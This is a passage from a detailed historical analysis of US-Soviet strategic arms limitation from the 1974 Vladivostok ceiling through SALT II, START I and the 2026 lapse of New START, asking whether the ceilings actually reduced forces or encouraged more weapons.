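The forecasts also treated Soviet plans as more or less fixed. According to an essay in the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, a retrospective on the agency's work, analysts almost never considered that Soviet programmes might partly be reactions to American ones. This seriously weakens the forecasts as projections of what would happen without an agreement. If SALT had failed, Washington might have built more and Moscow might have responded, or both might have carried on roughly as before, and the Soviet force of 1985 would have differed between the two cases.

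Ford told the press that without the accord the United States would have had to increase its strategic spending substantially. In private, officials were less sure. Ford had said in October that he doubted Congress would pay for a massive build-up, and on the morning of the press conference Kissinger described the alternative to the accord as "no programs and no agreement". If Kissinger was right, the United States would have stayed close to its plan and accepted a growing Soviet lead in numbers. That was a reason to want the accord, even though there would have been no American build-up for it to prevent.

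As Colby predicted, people attacked the estimates, though the best-known critics thought them too mild. In August 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, criticized the 1974 edition in a letter to Ford. Colby defended it that December and called the board's statements sweeping. CIA's *Briefing on NIE 11-3/8-75* (1975) shows that the agencies did not change their judgements much in the new edition but presented a more pessimistic outlook. A year later a group of outside experts, known as Team B, argued in CIA's *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis* (1976) that the agencies had misjudged Soviet objectives.

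The 1975 briefing gives another reason to doubt Ford's claim. Its drafter described Soviet programmes as unabated by détente and arms limitations, and warned of real dangers to the United States "with or without a SALT TWO agreement". He was thinking mainly of warheads and the threat to Minuteman, but he would hardly have written this if he had believed that the Vladivostok terms would greatly reduce Soviet forces.

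### The case against the ceiling

Senator Jackson thought 2,400 was too high. According to NZPA-Reuter's *Nuclear treaty support sought*, he wanted Congress to send the accord back for renegotiation. He had already got the equal totals he demanded in 1972, but now he wanted them lower. A reporter at Kissinger's news conference also associated Jackson with the argument that a slightly lower limit on MIRVed missiles might save a great deal of money, since a single Trident submarine carried 24 missiles and could cost over a billion dollars.

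Kissinger replied that the accord did not require the United States to spend more than it already planned. This answered the charge that the ceiling would raise spending, but it also conceded that the ceiling would save nothing from the existing programme, which was the complaint of those who had hoped for savings.

Other senators, including Edward Kennedy, Walter Mondale and Charles Mathias, wanted early reductions. Sloss described three groups of critics. The first favoured arms control but found little of it in the accord. The second feared that the Soviet Union would gain an advantage from its larger missiles. The third doubted that the accord would curb or stimulate the competition, and mostly objected to the administration's exaggerated claims. Nearly all the critics agreed that talks on reductions should not wait until the 1980s. Sloss expected the arms control supporters to accept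 the accord eventually, because they did not want to damage relations with Moscow. He thought their pressure had already had some effect, because the press reported that the two governments had revised the aide-memoire to let talks on reductions begin earlier.

Some critics thought launchers were the wrong thing to count. A reporter asked Ford how he could call the accord a cap when either side could put more and more warheads on larger missiles. Ford said the United States could do this too if its military wanted to, and called the flexibility a benefit of the agreement. When the reporter asked whether he would call that an arms race, Ford said it would be an attempt to achieve equality.

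Firmage and Henry quantified the complaint in *Vladivostok and Beyond*, a 1975 law review article. They calculated that the Soviet Union could replace 1,320 of its 1,410 silo-based missiles with larger MIRVed ones and go from 1,410 land-based warheads to 6,700 or more. Norris and colleagues count up to 6,420 Soviet ICBM warheads in 1984, so the forecast was good, though the Soviet Union reached that total with only 818 MIRVed ICBMs. Firmage and Henry wanted both countries to phase out land-based missiles before the Soviet Union could finish deploying MIRVs. This would have dealt with the threat they described, but the Soviet Union had most of its force on land and had just refused even to limit how many of its heavy missiles could carry MIRVs.

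In *Strategic Arms Limitation After SALT I* (Daedalus, 1975), Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist who had long worked on arms control, wrote that the Vladivostok accord placed no substantial controls on existing or planned weapons. The ceilings were high enough for both sides to deploy most of what they were planning. But he also credited the accord with settling several disputes that had blocked real limits, including those over American forward-based systems and British and French submarines. Negotiators now had a framework in which to seek lower numbers.

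Doty's description fits the United States better than the Soviet Union, which was already above 2,400 and would have had to retire some of its forces. He also listed throw weight among the disputes the two sides had resolved, though they had only agreed to leave it out. Still, he was right to separate the ceiling's effect on forces from its value for later talks. Ford conflated the two at his press conference.

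### Would a lower ceiling have required a build-up?

Kissinger's main answer to Jackson was that if the Senate wanted lower numbers, it should also vote another $5 billion to $10 billion for strategic forces, because only an American build-up would give Moscow a reason to agree. A reporter at Ford's press conference had put current strategic spending at about $15 billion a year, so the extra money would have equalled a third to two thirds of one year's budget. Kissinger added drily that after such a build-up, a ceiling of 2,400 might even count as a reduction for both sides.

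This argument has some merit for the total of 2,400, because the Soviet Union was well ahead in numbers and the United States was not adding launchers. But in October Kissinger had thought that 2,200 or 2,300 might be possible, and Washington did not spend long trying for either. He may have been right that 1,700 was out of reach without a build-up, but his case for 2,400 over 2,300 is much weaker.

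Kissinger himself undermined the argument in the case of MIRVed missiles, where the obstacle to a lower ceiling was largely the American plan. When a reporter asked why the MIRV limit was not lower, he said it came from American rather than Soviet proposals. The administration had based it on the minimum programme it considered necessary, he said, and "no major attempt was made to see whether a hundred less would have worked". Brezhnev had offered limits of 1,100 and 1,000 that spring, although for a shorter agreement.

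Kissinger also argued that the exact level hardly mattered, because both sides would have far more weapons than they needed at 2,400, 2,200 or 2,000. When he said this to the National Security Council, Schlesinger asked him not to repeat it in public, because talk of overkill would make it harder to get the defence budget through Congress. Sloss also thought that limits as much as 25 per cent lower, or about 1,800 launchers and bombers, would make little strategic difference. But if a difference of 200 weapons hardly mattered, the Soviet cut of 100 to 150 that Kissinger was presenting as an achievement hardly mattered either.

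His better argument was that a known ceiling for ten years would reduce uncertainty, because neither government would have to plan against the largest force the other might build. He told the reporters that the "nightmare" had always been technical improvement combined with growing numbers, and the accord removed the growth in numbers. This benefit required only that American planners feared Moscow might build 3,000 launchers, whether or not it intended to. Sloss accepted the point for launcher numbers, but noted that by then most people's worst cases involved missile accuracy, better ways of finding submarines and more warheads per missile, none of which the accord limited.

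Kissinger expected reductions to be easier once both sides' forces had stopped growing, and thought it would then help negotiators that a few hundred weapons mattered little. He also warned that renegotiation would convince Moscow that détente could not survive American politics. Congress never had to decide, because the two governments did not finish a treaty in 1975.

The ceiling probably did less to Soviet launcher numbers than Ford claimed. There is good evidence for a required cut of 100 to 150 and only weak evidence that Moscow would have gone far beyond its existing force. The results for the total of 2,400 are:

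| Yardstick | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Present force | Could add about 250 | Had to give up about 100 to 150 |
| Planned force | Could add 424 | Had to give up about 100, or could add 50 if it retired its old bombers anyway |
| Unconstrained projection | Probably no cut, as Congress seemed unwilling to pay for a larger force | A cut in all three projections, but of unknown size |

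## From the Vladivostok ceiling to actual reductions

Ford and Brezhnev meant to turn the Vladivostok accord into a treaty during 1975, but their governments took until June 1979, and the first treaty that cut long-range forces deeply came only in 1991. The early delay came mostly from disagreement over which weapons the ceiling of 2,400 should cover, above all the American cruise missile and a new Soviet bomber, the Backfire. Little of it came from disagreement over the figure itself.

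### Cruise missiles and the Backfire

A cruise missile is a small pilotless jet that can fly low enough to avoid radar. The Pentagon was developing one version for bombers and another for ships and submarines. According to the Department of Defense history, the Soviet Union had neither a comparable programme nor the technology to start one.

The accord counted missiles on bombers individually if their range was over 600 kilometres. American negotiators held that this applied only to ballistic missiles, and offered to count cruise missiles only if their range was over 3,000 kilometres. Soviet negotiators wanted to count cruise missiles too. A B-52 with 20 long-range cruise missiles would count once towards the ceiling on the American reading and 20 times on the Soviet one. On the Soviet reading, 120 such aircraft would have filled the allowance of 2,400.

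In August 1975 Dobrynin complained to Kissinger that the American position allowed "11,000 free warheads". That figure was a worst case, equal to about 20 missiles for every heavy bomber the United States owned, including those in storage. He also said the Politburo had hoped to cut military spending and would now have to pay for better air defences and its own cruise missile programme.

The Pentagon had several uses in mind for cruise missiles. Missiles carried by bombers could get through Soviet air defences. Missiles at sea could carry conventional warheads, and a few could carry nuclear warheads for a limited war. Schlesinger's example was a strike on Murmansk if the Soviet Union invaded Norway, and he thought 50 or 60 missiles would be enough for such missions. A 600-kilometre range limit would have ruled out most of these uses.

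The Backfire was a Soviet medium bomber that American officials believed could reach the United States on a one-way flight. They wanted to count it as a heavy bomber, although the Pentagon had concluded that it was designed mainly for targets closer to the Soviet Union. Brezhnev insisted that it was not an intercontinental aircraft and, according to Kissinger, "exploded" over the subject when he met Ford in Helsinki in July 1975. The United States had a medium bomber with similar performance, the FB-111. If the talks covered both aircraft, the Soviets could reopen the argument about forward-based systems that they had set aside at Vladivostok.

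American officials were discussing a Soviet plan for 375 Backfire bombers. Adding these to the 2,504 weapons the Soviet Union later declared gives 2,879, which is 479 above the ceiling of 2,400. In 1974 Washington had debated whether to set the ceiling at 2,200 or 2,500. That difference of 300 was smaller than the planned Backfire force, so the decision whether to count the Backfire mattered more to the Soviet Union than the choice between those ceilings.

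Kissinger went to Moscow in January 1976 with an offer that counted the Backfire under the 2,400 ceiling. In exchange, bombers and surface ships with long-range cruise missiles would count under the 1,320 limit on MIRVed missiles. While he was there, Ford asked the acting chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Admiral James Holloway, how many cruise missiles the Navy could put on a ship. Holloway answered, "We have no surface ship SLCM [sea-launched cruise missile] program at this time." He explained that the Pentagon had included surface ships partly to help kill the idea of putting the missiles on them. Ford was astonished to learn that his negotiators were trading away something the Navy didn't want.

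Brezhnev proposed allowing cruise missiles with ranges over 600 kilometres only on heavy bombers, and leaving the Backfire out of the treaty in return for Soviet assurances about its range. The Pentagon disliked this, and Donald Rumsfeld, who had replaced Schlesinger as defense secretary, suggested signing a treaty on the undisputed weapons and dealing with the others later. Kissinger sent that proposal in February. Brezhnev rejected it in March, and the talks were still deadlocked when Ford left office in January 1977.

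### Carter's proposal of March 1977

Jimmy Carter wanted much lower numbers than Ford had accepted, but Brezhnev wanted to start from the existing accord. Dobrynin (1977) recorded in *From the Journal of A. F. Dobrynin* that in February he gave Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, a letter in which Brezhnev discussed a realistic approach to disarmament and the Vladivostok agreement.

On 21 March Vance outlined the new American position to Dobrynin. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive (1977), he said both sides should begin real reductions instead of "merely adapting to the approximate actual levels of weapons" they had or planned. He suggested that each side have up to 2,000 launchers and bombers, including up to 1,200 MIRVed missiles. Dobrynin (1977) noted in *From the Journal of Dobrynin, A.F* that Vance also wanted the Soviet Union to have about 150 heavy SS-18s instead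 of 300.

In remarks published by the American Presidency Project, Carter later said the proposal would also have stopped the development and deployment of new weapons and frozen ICBMs at about 550. He evidently meant MIRVed ICBMs, since the United States had 550 Minuteman IIIs.

Vance criticized the same feature of the Vladivostok ceiling that Iklé and Jackson had disliked, but his own numbers also fitted the American programme closely. The table compares them with the American plan of 1974, which Carter was free to change, and with the best available figure for each Soviet programme.

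| Proposed limit | Ceiling | American slack | Soviet slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers and bombers | 2,000 | 24 | About −500 |
| MIRVed missiles | 1,200 | −86 | About 200, if Moscow wanted only its minimum of 1,000 |
| MIRVed ICBMs | 550 | 0 | −268, judging by the 818 it had in 1984 |
| SS-18s or similar | 150 | No such missiles | About −150 |

The United States would have given up its planned M-X missile, a real concession, and perhaps 86 MIRVed missiles. The Soviet Union would have had to scrap about a fifth of its force and half of its heaviest missiles.

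Vance took this proposal to Moscow at the end of March, along with a more modest alternative that would postpone the cruise missile and Backfire issues and settle everything else. The Soviet government rejected both. Brezhnev had turned down a proposal much like the second one a year earlier.

According to the summary of the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Talks Between A.A.Gromyko and Cyrus Vance* (1977), the Soviet side saw Carter's main proposal as contravening the Vladivostok accord. The complaint was reasonable, because Brezhnev had made concessions to get the ceiling of 2,400. He had given up his lead of 200 launchers and stopped asking for compensation for British and French submarines and American aircraft in Europe. Carter kept those concessions but wanted to lower the ceiling, which would also have made the uncounted Western weapons relatively more important.

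Carter could answer that an aide-memoire was not a treaty and that two years of negotiation had failed to turn it into one. It is also hard to tell how much the precedent mattered, because Moscow had good reason to refuse such a lopsided proposal even without the earlier accord. Nobody offered a lower ceiling with more evenly shared cuts, so the episode doesn't show that the Soviet Union would have refused one.

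The short deadlock ended in May, when Vance and Gromyko agreed in Geneva on a general framework for an eight-year agreement, according to a newspaper report in New Zealand's Papers Past archive. Both said serious differences remained, including over which weapons to cover. Negotiators again started from the Vladivostok terms, although the Americans had obtained slightly lower numbers by the time the treaty was ready.

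### What SALT II required

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. The treaty (American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*) kept the ceiling of 2,400 for each side until January 1981, when it was to fall to 2,250. The old MIRV limit of 1,320 was extended to cover bombers equipped with long-range cruise missiles. Within that limit, each side could have at most 1,200 MIRVed missiles, of which at most 820 could be ICBMs.

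Each government also declared its forces on the day of signature:

| Weapons | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| SLBM launchers | 656 | 950 |
| Heavy bombers | 573 | 156 |
| Total | 2,283 | 2,504 |

These are the numbers of weapons that each side could have added to its declared force, or, where the figure is negative, would have had to remove:

| Limit | Ceiling | United States | Soviet Union |
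|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers and bombers, at first | 2,400 | 117 | −104 |
| Launchers and bombers, from 1981 | 2,250 | −33 | −254 |
| MIRVed missiles and bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 | 271 | 568 |
| MIRVed missiles | 1,200 | 154 | 448 |
| MIRVed ICBMs | 820 | 270 | 212 |

The Soviet Union would have had to dismantle 104 weapons within three to six months of the treaty's entry into force, depending on the type, and another 150 during 1981. These 254 weapons made up about 10 per cent of its force. It could have done so by retiring its 156 old bombers and 98 of the 790 ICBMs that did not carry MIRVs. Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact* predicted that it would choose ICBMs from the early 1960s.

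The American cut of 33 would have been easier still, because the treaty counted aircraft in storage. Norris and colleagues count 376 American bombers in operational units at the end of 1979, about 200 fewer than the number declared. The United States could have met the limit by cutting up stored B-52s. Counting stored aircraft probably also explains why Time's *Vance and Gromyko work on the last details of an arms pact* reported that the Pentagon, with about 2,150 weapons deployed, could add to its forces under the treaty.

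SALT II also dealt with problems that the earlier agreements had left open. It tightened the vague 1972 rule on silo dimensions by limiting the increase in volume to 32 per cent, which is the increase when a silo's diameter grows by 15 per cent and its depth stays the same (1.15² ≈ 1.32). It also defined a heavy ICBM as one with a greater launch weight or throw weight than the SS-19, the heaviest light missile in service. Moscow had wanted to use launch weight alone. Including throw weight addressed Schlesinger's 1975 warning that, under a definition based only on launch weight, better propellants could let a "light" missile carry far more.

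The most important new rule limited the number of warheads on a missile. Neither side could put more on an existing type of ICBM than it had already tested, and the one new type that each side could build was limited to ten. The SS-18 was also limited to ten. It could have carried 23 if each warhead had used only about 380 kilograms of throw weight, as on a Minuteman III. Soviet warheads were probably heavier, so the real capacity was lower, but the rule still kept the Soviet Union from putting perhaps thousands more warheads on the missiles it already had.

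On cruise missiles and the Backfire, the treaty came close to the terms that Brezhnev had offered Kissinger in January 1976. Only bombers could carry air-launched cruise missiles with a range of more than 600 kilometres. A protocol banned the deployment of longer-range cruise missiles on land and at sea, but only until the end of 1981. The Backfire stayed outside the ceiling. Brezhnev promised Carter in writing not to extend its range so that it could strike the United States, and confirmed that production would not exceed 30 aircraft a year. In three and a half years of further negotiation, Washington had gained the production limit and an early end to the restrictions on cruise missiles on ships.

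The United States also got most of what it wanted for its bombers. Each aircraft with cruise missiles counted as one, whatever its load, as long as the fleet carried no more than 28 missiles per aircraft on average. With its existing 1,046 MIRVed missiles, the United States could have had 274 such bombers carrying 7,672 cruise missiles, not very far below the figure that had alarmed Dobrynin.

### A treaty that both sides observed without ratifying

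The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and in January Carter asked the Senate to postpone its debate on the treaty. The Senate never voted on it. President Reagan had called SALT II fatally flawed, but he announced in 1982 that the United States would not undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint.

The deadlines for dismantling weapons depended on the treaty's entry into force, which never happened, so Moscow never had to meet them. The Soviet force stayed almost exactly the same size through 1985, and the reduction of 254, the clearest improvement on the Vladivostok terms, did not take place.

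The limits on MIRVed missiles had more effect, because neither side had reached them in 1979. The Soviet Union had 608 MIRVed ICBMs that June and was still adding to them. By 1984 it had 818, two below the ceiling of 820. That is too close to be a coincidence, but it doesn't prove that Moscow would have built more without the ceiling. Soviet negotiators may have accepted 820 because it matched their plan.

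The 1,200 limit on MIRVed missiles did begin to bind the United States, which in 1974 had planned to have 1,286. In 1985, when a new Trident submarine was about to put the country over the limit, Reagan decided to dismantle the missile tubes of an older Poseidon submarine. He gave up the policy the next year, citing Soviet violations. In November 1986 the Air Force put one more B-52 with cruise missiles into service than the limit of 1,320 allowed.

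### START I and the change of unit

President George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, in Moscow in July 1991. It limited each side to 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 accountable warheads. Accountable warheads were those the treaty's rules attributed to each missile or bomber, whether or not it carried them. The rules undercounted bomber weapons, because an aircraft without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead even if it carried a dozen or more bombs and short-range missiles.

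Unlike the Vladivostok ceiling, the new limits were far below what each side had. The starting figures are those the two governments exchanged for September 1990.

| | Declared in 1990 | START I limit | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| US delivery vehicles | 2,246 | 1,600 | 29% |
| Soviet delivery vehicles | 2,500 | 1,600 | 36% |
| US accountable warheads | 10,563 | 6,000 | 43% |
| Soviet accountable warheads | 10,271 | 6,000 | 42% |

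The total numbers of launchers and bombers had barely changed since the 1979 declarations. Warheads, which had multiplied under the launcher limits, were now cut more than launchers and bombers. A government could no longer offset the loss of a launcher by putting more warheads on the ones it kept.

Inspections made it practical to limit warheads, which satellites could not count. START I let each side send inspectors to the other's bases to check the number of warheads on selected missiles. Brezhnev's government had refused such inspections throughout SALT.

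START I also limited each side to 154 heavy ICBMs, half of the Soviet Union's 308. This was almost the number Vance had suggested in March 1977. In two respects the treaty therefore looked more like the proposal that Moscow had rejected for abandoning the Vladivostok accord than like the accord itself:

| Limit for each side | Vladivostok, 1974 | Carter's proposal, 1977 | SALT II, 1979 | START I, 1991 |
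|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers and bombers | 2,400 | 2,000 | 2,250 | 1,600 |
| Heavy ICBMs | No new silos | 150 | No new silos | 154 |
| Warheads | None | None proposed in total | A maximum per missile | 6,000 in total |

### Was the loose ceiling a necessary first step?

Kissinger and other supporters of the Vladivostok accord expected it to lead to reductions. Schlesinger argued in December 1974 that, with a ceiling agreed, the United States could say it was ready to discuss cuts seriously. SALT II's joint statement made "significant and substantial reductions" an aim of the next round, and START I eventually produced them.

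The sequence alone doesn't show that the earlier ceilings were necessary for reductions. For most of the sixteen and a half years between Vladivostok and START I, the promised reductions did not come. When Reagan proposed deep cuts in 1982, the Soviet Union rejected his terms. Its negotiators left the talks at the end of 1983, after American missiles began arriving in Europe. By then the Soviet Union had lived under agreed ceilings for more than a decade.

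Gorbachev came to power in March 1985. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, he and Reagan agreed in principle on the limits of 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads, but the summit then broke down over Reagan's plan for missile defences in space. The following month the United States exceeded SALT II's limits, yet the two governments still based START I on the Reykjavik numbers. The old ceilings therefore seem not to have been essential to START I.

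Intermediate-range missiles are an even clearer counterexample. SALT never limited them. In 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two governments went from no limit to zero without first agreeing on a high ceiling. The treaty also established the practice of sending inspectors to each other's missile bases.

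Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* gives some of the credit for INF and START I to Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 Geneva statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The statement was more likely a sign of the political change than a cause of it. Gorbachev accepted terms that earlier Soviet leaders had refused, including inspections, unequal cuts in intermediate-range missiles and the loss of half the SS-18s. The best evidence for the political explanation is that the Soviets had rejected nearly the same demand on heavy missiles in 1977.

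The comparison is imperfect because the United States accepted large cuts of its own in 1991, whereas in 1977 it had asked for them mostly from the Soviet Union. Soviet economic trouble also made a large missile force harder to afford. The Soviet Union broke up five months after START I was signed, and the treaty did not enter into force until December 1994. By the end of the 1990s Russia was retiring old missiles faster than it could replace them, so even these limits eventually required little of it beyond the cuts its budget had already forced.

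The SALT agreements still helped negotiators work out the details. After Reykjavik they needed almost five years to settle how to count bombers, cruise missiles and mobile launchers. From SALT they already had agreed names and definitions for most of the weapons, a commission for handling disputes, and a rule that counted every missile of a type tested with MIRVs as MIRVed. The 1979 data exchange had also established that Moscow would declare its own forces.

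SALT II may also have left fewer missiles to remove, if it kept the Soviet Union from putting more warheads on each SS-18 or deploying more than 820 MIRVed ICBMs. But those tighter limits were added in 1979. Vladivostok's ceiling of 2,400 contributed much less, since the Soviet force stayed above it. The case for Vladivostok as a stepping stone rests mainly on the definitions that negotiators worked out while trying to apply it, and they would have needed most of those definitions for a lower ceiling too.

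### The end of New START

The last treaty in this series was New START, which Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed in 2010. It allowed each side 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, less than a third of the launchers and bombers permitted at Vladivostok. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), on-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that both governments said they were still observing the treaty's numerical limits.

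New START expired on 5 February 2026, which left the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century. Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if Washington did the same, but President Trump did not take up the offer. When reporters asked about a possible six-month informal arrangement, Putin's spokesman said it was "hard to imagine any informal extension in this sphere". Washington and Moscow had earlier observed SALT II informally for about seven years.

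On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement set out no steps towards limits on nuclear arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). China has traditionally refused to take part in arms control with the United States and Russia until they make deep cuts. Xi did not repeat that condition in his statement before the meeting, but it is unclear whether the omission was significant.

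Several of the old disputes have returned, now with China involved. The United States wants any new treaty to include China, and Russia wants it to cover Britain and France, whose submarines Brezhnev had cited in 1974. El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* (2026) gives independent estimates of about 1,800 deployed warheads each for the United States and Russia. These figures exceed New START's limit of 1,550 partly because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead. China has about 620 warheads in total, of which perhaps 34 are deployed, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030.

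If the three countries agreed on equal ceilings at the New START level, China could deploy every warhead the Pentagon expects it to have in 2030 and then add several hundred more. A ceiling low enough to restrain China's build-up would require the United States and Russia to make very large cuts first. Trump told Fox News before the summit that when he asks China to stop building, it asks whether he will give up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing to do".

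## The charge that the agreements encouraged more weapons

Some critics thought the SALT agreements had led both countries to build more weapons. In June 1979, a week before Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II, the West German magazine Der Spiegel called the treaty mainly a new incentive for another round of the arms race. The Department of Defense history likewise describes SALT as worsening the arms race, because it left MIRV technology unlimited and explicitly permitted modernization.

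The more common complaint was that SALT had failed to stop the build-up, and even supporters of the treaties conceded this. According to *Reflections The SALT Process*, a Pentagon witness named Perry testified in favour of SALT II but admitted that SALT I had essentially no success in reducing offensive weapons, noting that both countries had added about 3,000 warheads since 1972. *Arms Control With and Without Agreements* notes that conservatives and liberals agreed on this point, though they agreed on little else. But an agreement does not cause a weapons programme merely by failing to restrict it. To show that SALT encouraged weapons, critics need to identify weapons that a government built or kept because of the agreements or the talks.

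The agreements could have encouraged more weapons in three ways. A government might treat a ceiling as a target and build up to it. Officials might use the talks to win money for weapons, either as bargaining chips or to secure the military's consent. Or a signed agreement might make large arsenals respectable and weaken public pressure for cuts. The evidence is best for the second, although Congress and later presidents stopped or delayed several of the weapons promoted in this way.

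### Whether the ceiling became a target

At Ford's press conference on 2 December 1974, a reporter said the United States was not yet at the 2,400 ceiling and asked whether Ford meant to stay below it or try to reach it. Ford said he would stay below it, as the accord required, "but we do have an obligation to stay up to that ceiling". He said his budget would keep American strategic forces at that level or aimed at it. Asked how many years the spending would continue, he said it would last until the two countries could negotiate lower limits.

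He had said much the same in private that morning, telling his advisers that with a cap in place they had to "fight to keep our forces up to the agreed level", according to the minutes of the National Security Council (1974). Kissinger said that if Congress refused, the result would be "perceived inferiority". He also worried that Moscow might hold up the final treaty if it thought the United States had no chance of reaching its permitted levels. He therefore wanted a defence budget of at least the $94.6 billion that Schlesinger had requested. Ford understood that the budget office wanted about $93 billion. He said he would discuss both the substance of the request and the perceptions the agreement had created.

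Eight days after the summit, the accord had become an argument in a dispute over roughly $1.6 billion for the whole defence budget, not just for missiles and bombers.

General Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, drew a similar lesson. The Press' *U.S. view of Vladivostok* (1974) reported that he indicated he favoured a build-up of strategic forces within the new limits. But his quoted words, that the country had to ensure "the adequacy of our strategic arsenal" within the agreed constraints, were vaguer and could mean replacing old weapons with new ones.

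The accord did not oblige either side to reach 2,400. Ford probably meant that the United States could hardly claim equality if it stayed far below a limit the Soviet Union had already reached. His own staff were soon more careful. On 14 December two of Kissinger's aides, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, drafted a statement for newspaper editors saying that the accord "itself requires no additional programs" (*SALT Fact Sheet*, 1974). They advised the White House not to send editors the transcripts of Ford's and Schlesinger's press conferences, because the transcripts contained inaccuracies that might mislead. They did not list the inaccuracies, but Ford's "obligation" is a likely candidate.

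American forces shrank after 1974, when they should have grown if the ceiling had worked as a target. The table compares several ceilings with the forces the two countries planned and later had, using figures from the earlier sections and one new figure from Lodal and Sonnenfeldt.

| Limit | Ceiling | Planned force | Later force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US submarine launchers, 1972 | 710 | 656 | 656 in 1979 |
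| US launchers and bombers, 1974 | 2,400 | 1,976 | 1,965 in 1985 |
| US MIRVed missiles, 1974 | 1,320 | 1,286 or 1,450 | About 1,200 in 1985 |
| Soviet submarine launchers, 1972 | 950 | Unknown | 950 in 1979 |
| Soviet launchers and bombers, 1974 | 2,400 | About 2,500 | 2,538 in 1985 |
| Soviet MIRVed ICBMs, 1979 | 820 | Unknown | 818 in 1984 |

In 1985, the last year the accord was meant to cover, the United States was 435 below the ceiling of 2,400 and only 11 below the plan that Kissinger had described before Vladivostok. The close match is partly luck, since the Air Force still had B-52s it had expected to retire and hardly any of the 240 B-1s it had expected to buy. But the ceiling clearly did not raise the American total. Even with stored aircraft included, as they were under the treaty, the American force was below the ceiling.

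Of the two planned figures for American MIRVed missiles, 1,286 is Kissinger's. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt took theirs from the Pentagon's five-year programme, which projected 1,450 by fiscal year 1983:

600 Minuteman III + 154 M-X + 480 Poseidon + 216 Trident = 1,450

The ceiling of 1,320 required a cut of 130, or about 9 per cent, from this programme, instead of leaving a little room above it. Congress never funds many of the items in a five-year programme, so the higher figure may reflect what the Pentagon hoped for more than what the country would have built. Still, a limit below the Pentagon's own programme is hard to describe as an incentive to build more, and the United States did not reach that limit with missiles alone during the accord's intended term.

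The Soviet Union ended up at or almost at two of its ceilings. This doesn't settle whether the ceilings acted as targets, because a government that wanted 1,100 submarine launchers and had to stop at 950 would have ended up with the same number as one that wanted 800 and built more because it could. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the Soviet Union planned. The United States estimated in 1972 that Moscow would build more than the agreement allowed, but its estimates were probably too high.

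Thomas Schelling, an economist and one of the founders of arms control theory, wrote in *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?* (Foreign Affairs, winter 1985–86) that it often looked as if "it is the arms negotiations that are driving the arms race". He complained that negotiators had stopped asking what kinds of weapons each side had and started counting them, which he said led governments to match enemy capabilities "whether we like them or not". He considered the negotiations on offensive weapons "mostly mindless" and the ABM Treaty the end point of successful arms control. Michael Krepon quotes the article at length in a 2013 Arms Control Wonk essay of the same title.

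Schelling wanted each side to have retaliatory weapons that could survive an attack and were no use for striking first. He did not think smaller numbers were better in themselves. By his standard, replacing vulnerable missiles with the same number of submarine missiles would be an improvement.

His complaint about matching describes the American position at Vladivostok well. Ford insisted on a right to 2,400 although Kissinger saw little military value in the last 200. But the United States never used that right, so the urge to match affected the treaty more than the American force here. The urge had more influence on the M-X, which Schlesinger wanted partly because Soviet missiles had more throw weight. The agreements did not limit throw weight, so the M-X is a better example of matching the enemy than of building up to a ceiling.

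Richard Nixon's support for a missile defence site to protect Washington, which the ABM Treaty allowed, is the clearest case of a president seeking a weapon because a treaty permitted it. In June 1972, according to the State Department's *Conversation Among President Nixon, Secretary of State Rogers, and the President's Assistant*, Nixon reminded his colleagues that he had never wanted the site. But he had told congressional leaders that he did, because failing to build it after negotiating for it would send Moscow the wrong signal. Secretary of State William Rogers thought the site might have some psychological advantage even if it was a waste of money. Congress refused to fund it.

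### The price of military consent

Kissinger called the Washington site "one major mistake we made in this bloody negotiation". He said that Laird, the Joint Chiefs and other advisers had recommended it, and that Laird had guaranteed in writing that Congress would approve it. He thought that without the Washington site, the United States could have kept the one it was already building at Malmstrom, and he wished the White House had told the military to go to hell.

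On 6 June 1972, eleven days after the signing, Laird told reporters that he could not support the agreements if Congress rejected funds for a new missile submarine and other offensive weapons. Rogers told Nixon that Laird was insisting on Trident and the B-1 bomber.

Nixon wanted both weapons too, but thought Laird had been "too belligerent, too threatening". An open link between the agreements and the weapons might start a fight with senators such as William Fulbright, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee. Rogers saw the opposite danger, that Jackson might refuse to ratify anything until he knew what would happen to the defence budget. Kissinger suggested saying that the agreements and the weapons were each justified in their own right. The White House briefing notes from the National Security Archive had been closer to Laird's position. According to the notes, Congress could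 make the agreement more effective by approving it early and strongly supporting Trident, the B-1 and the Washington site.

The White House had protected Trident before the summit. In the State Department's *Conversation Among President Nixon, the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger told Nixon and Laird that "we must have an agreement that preserves the ULMS", as Trident was then called. Nixon replied that people would pick at the agreement "in every damn respect" and that he had to avoid the charge that the Soviets had outwitted him.

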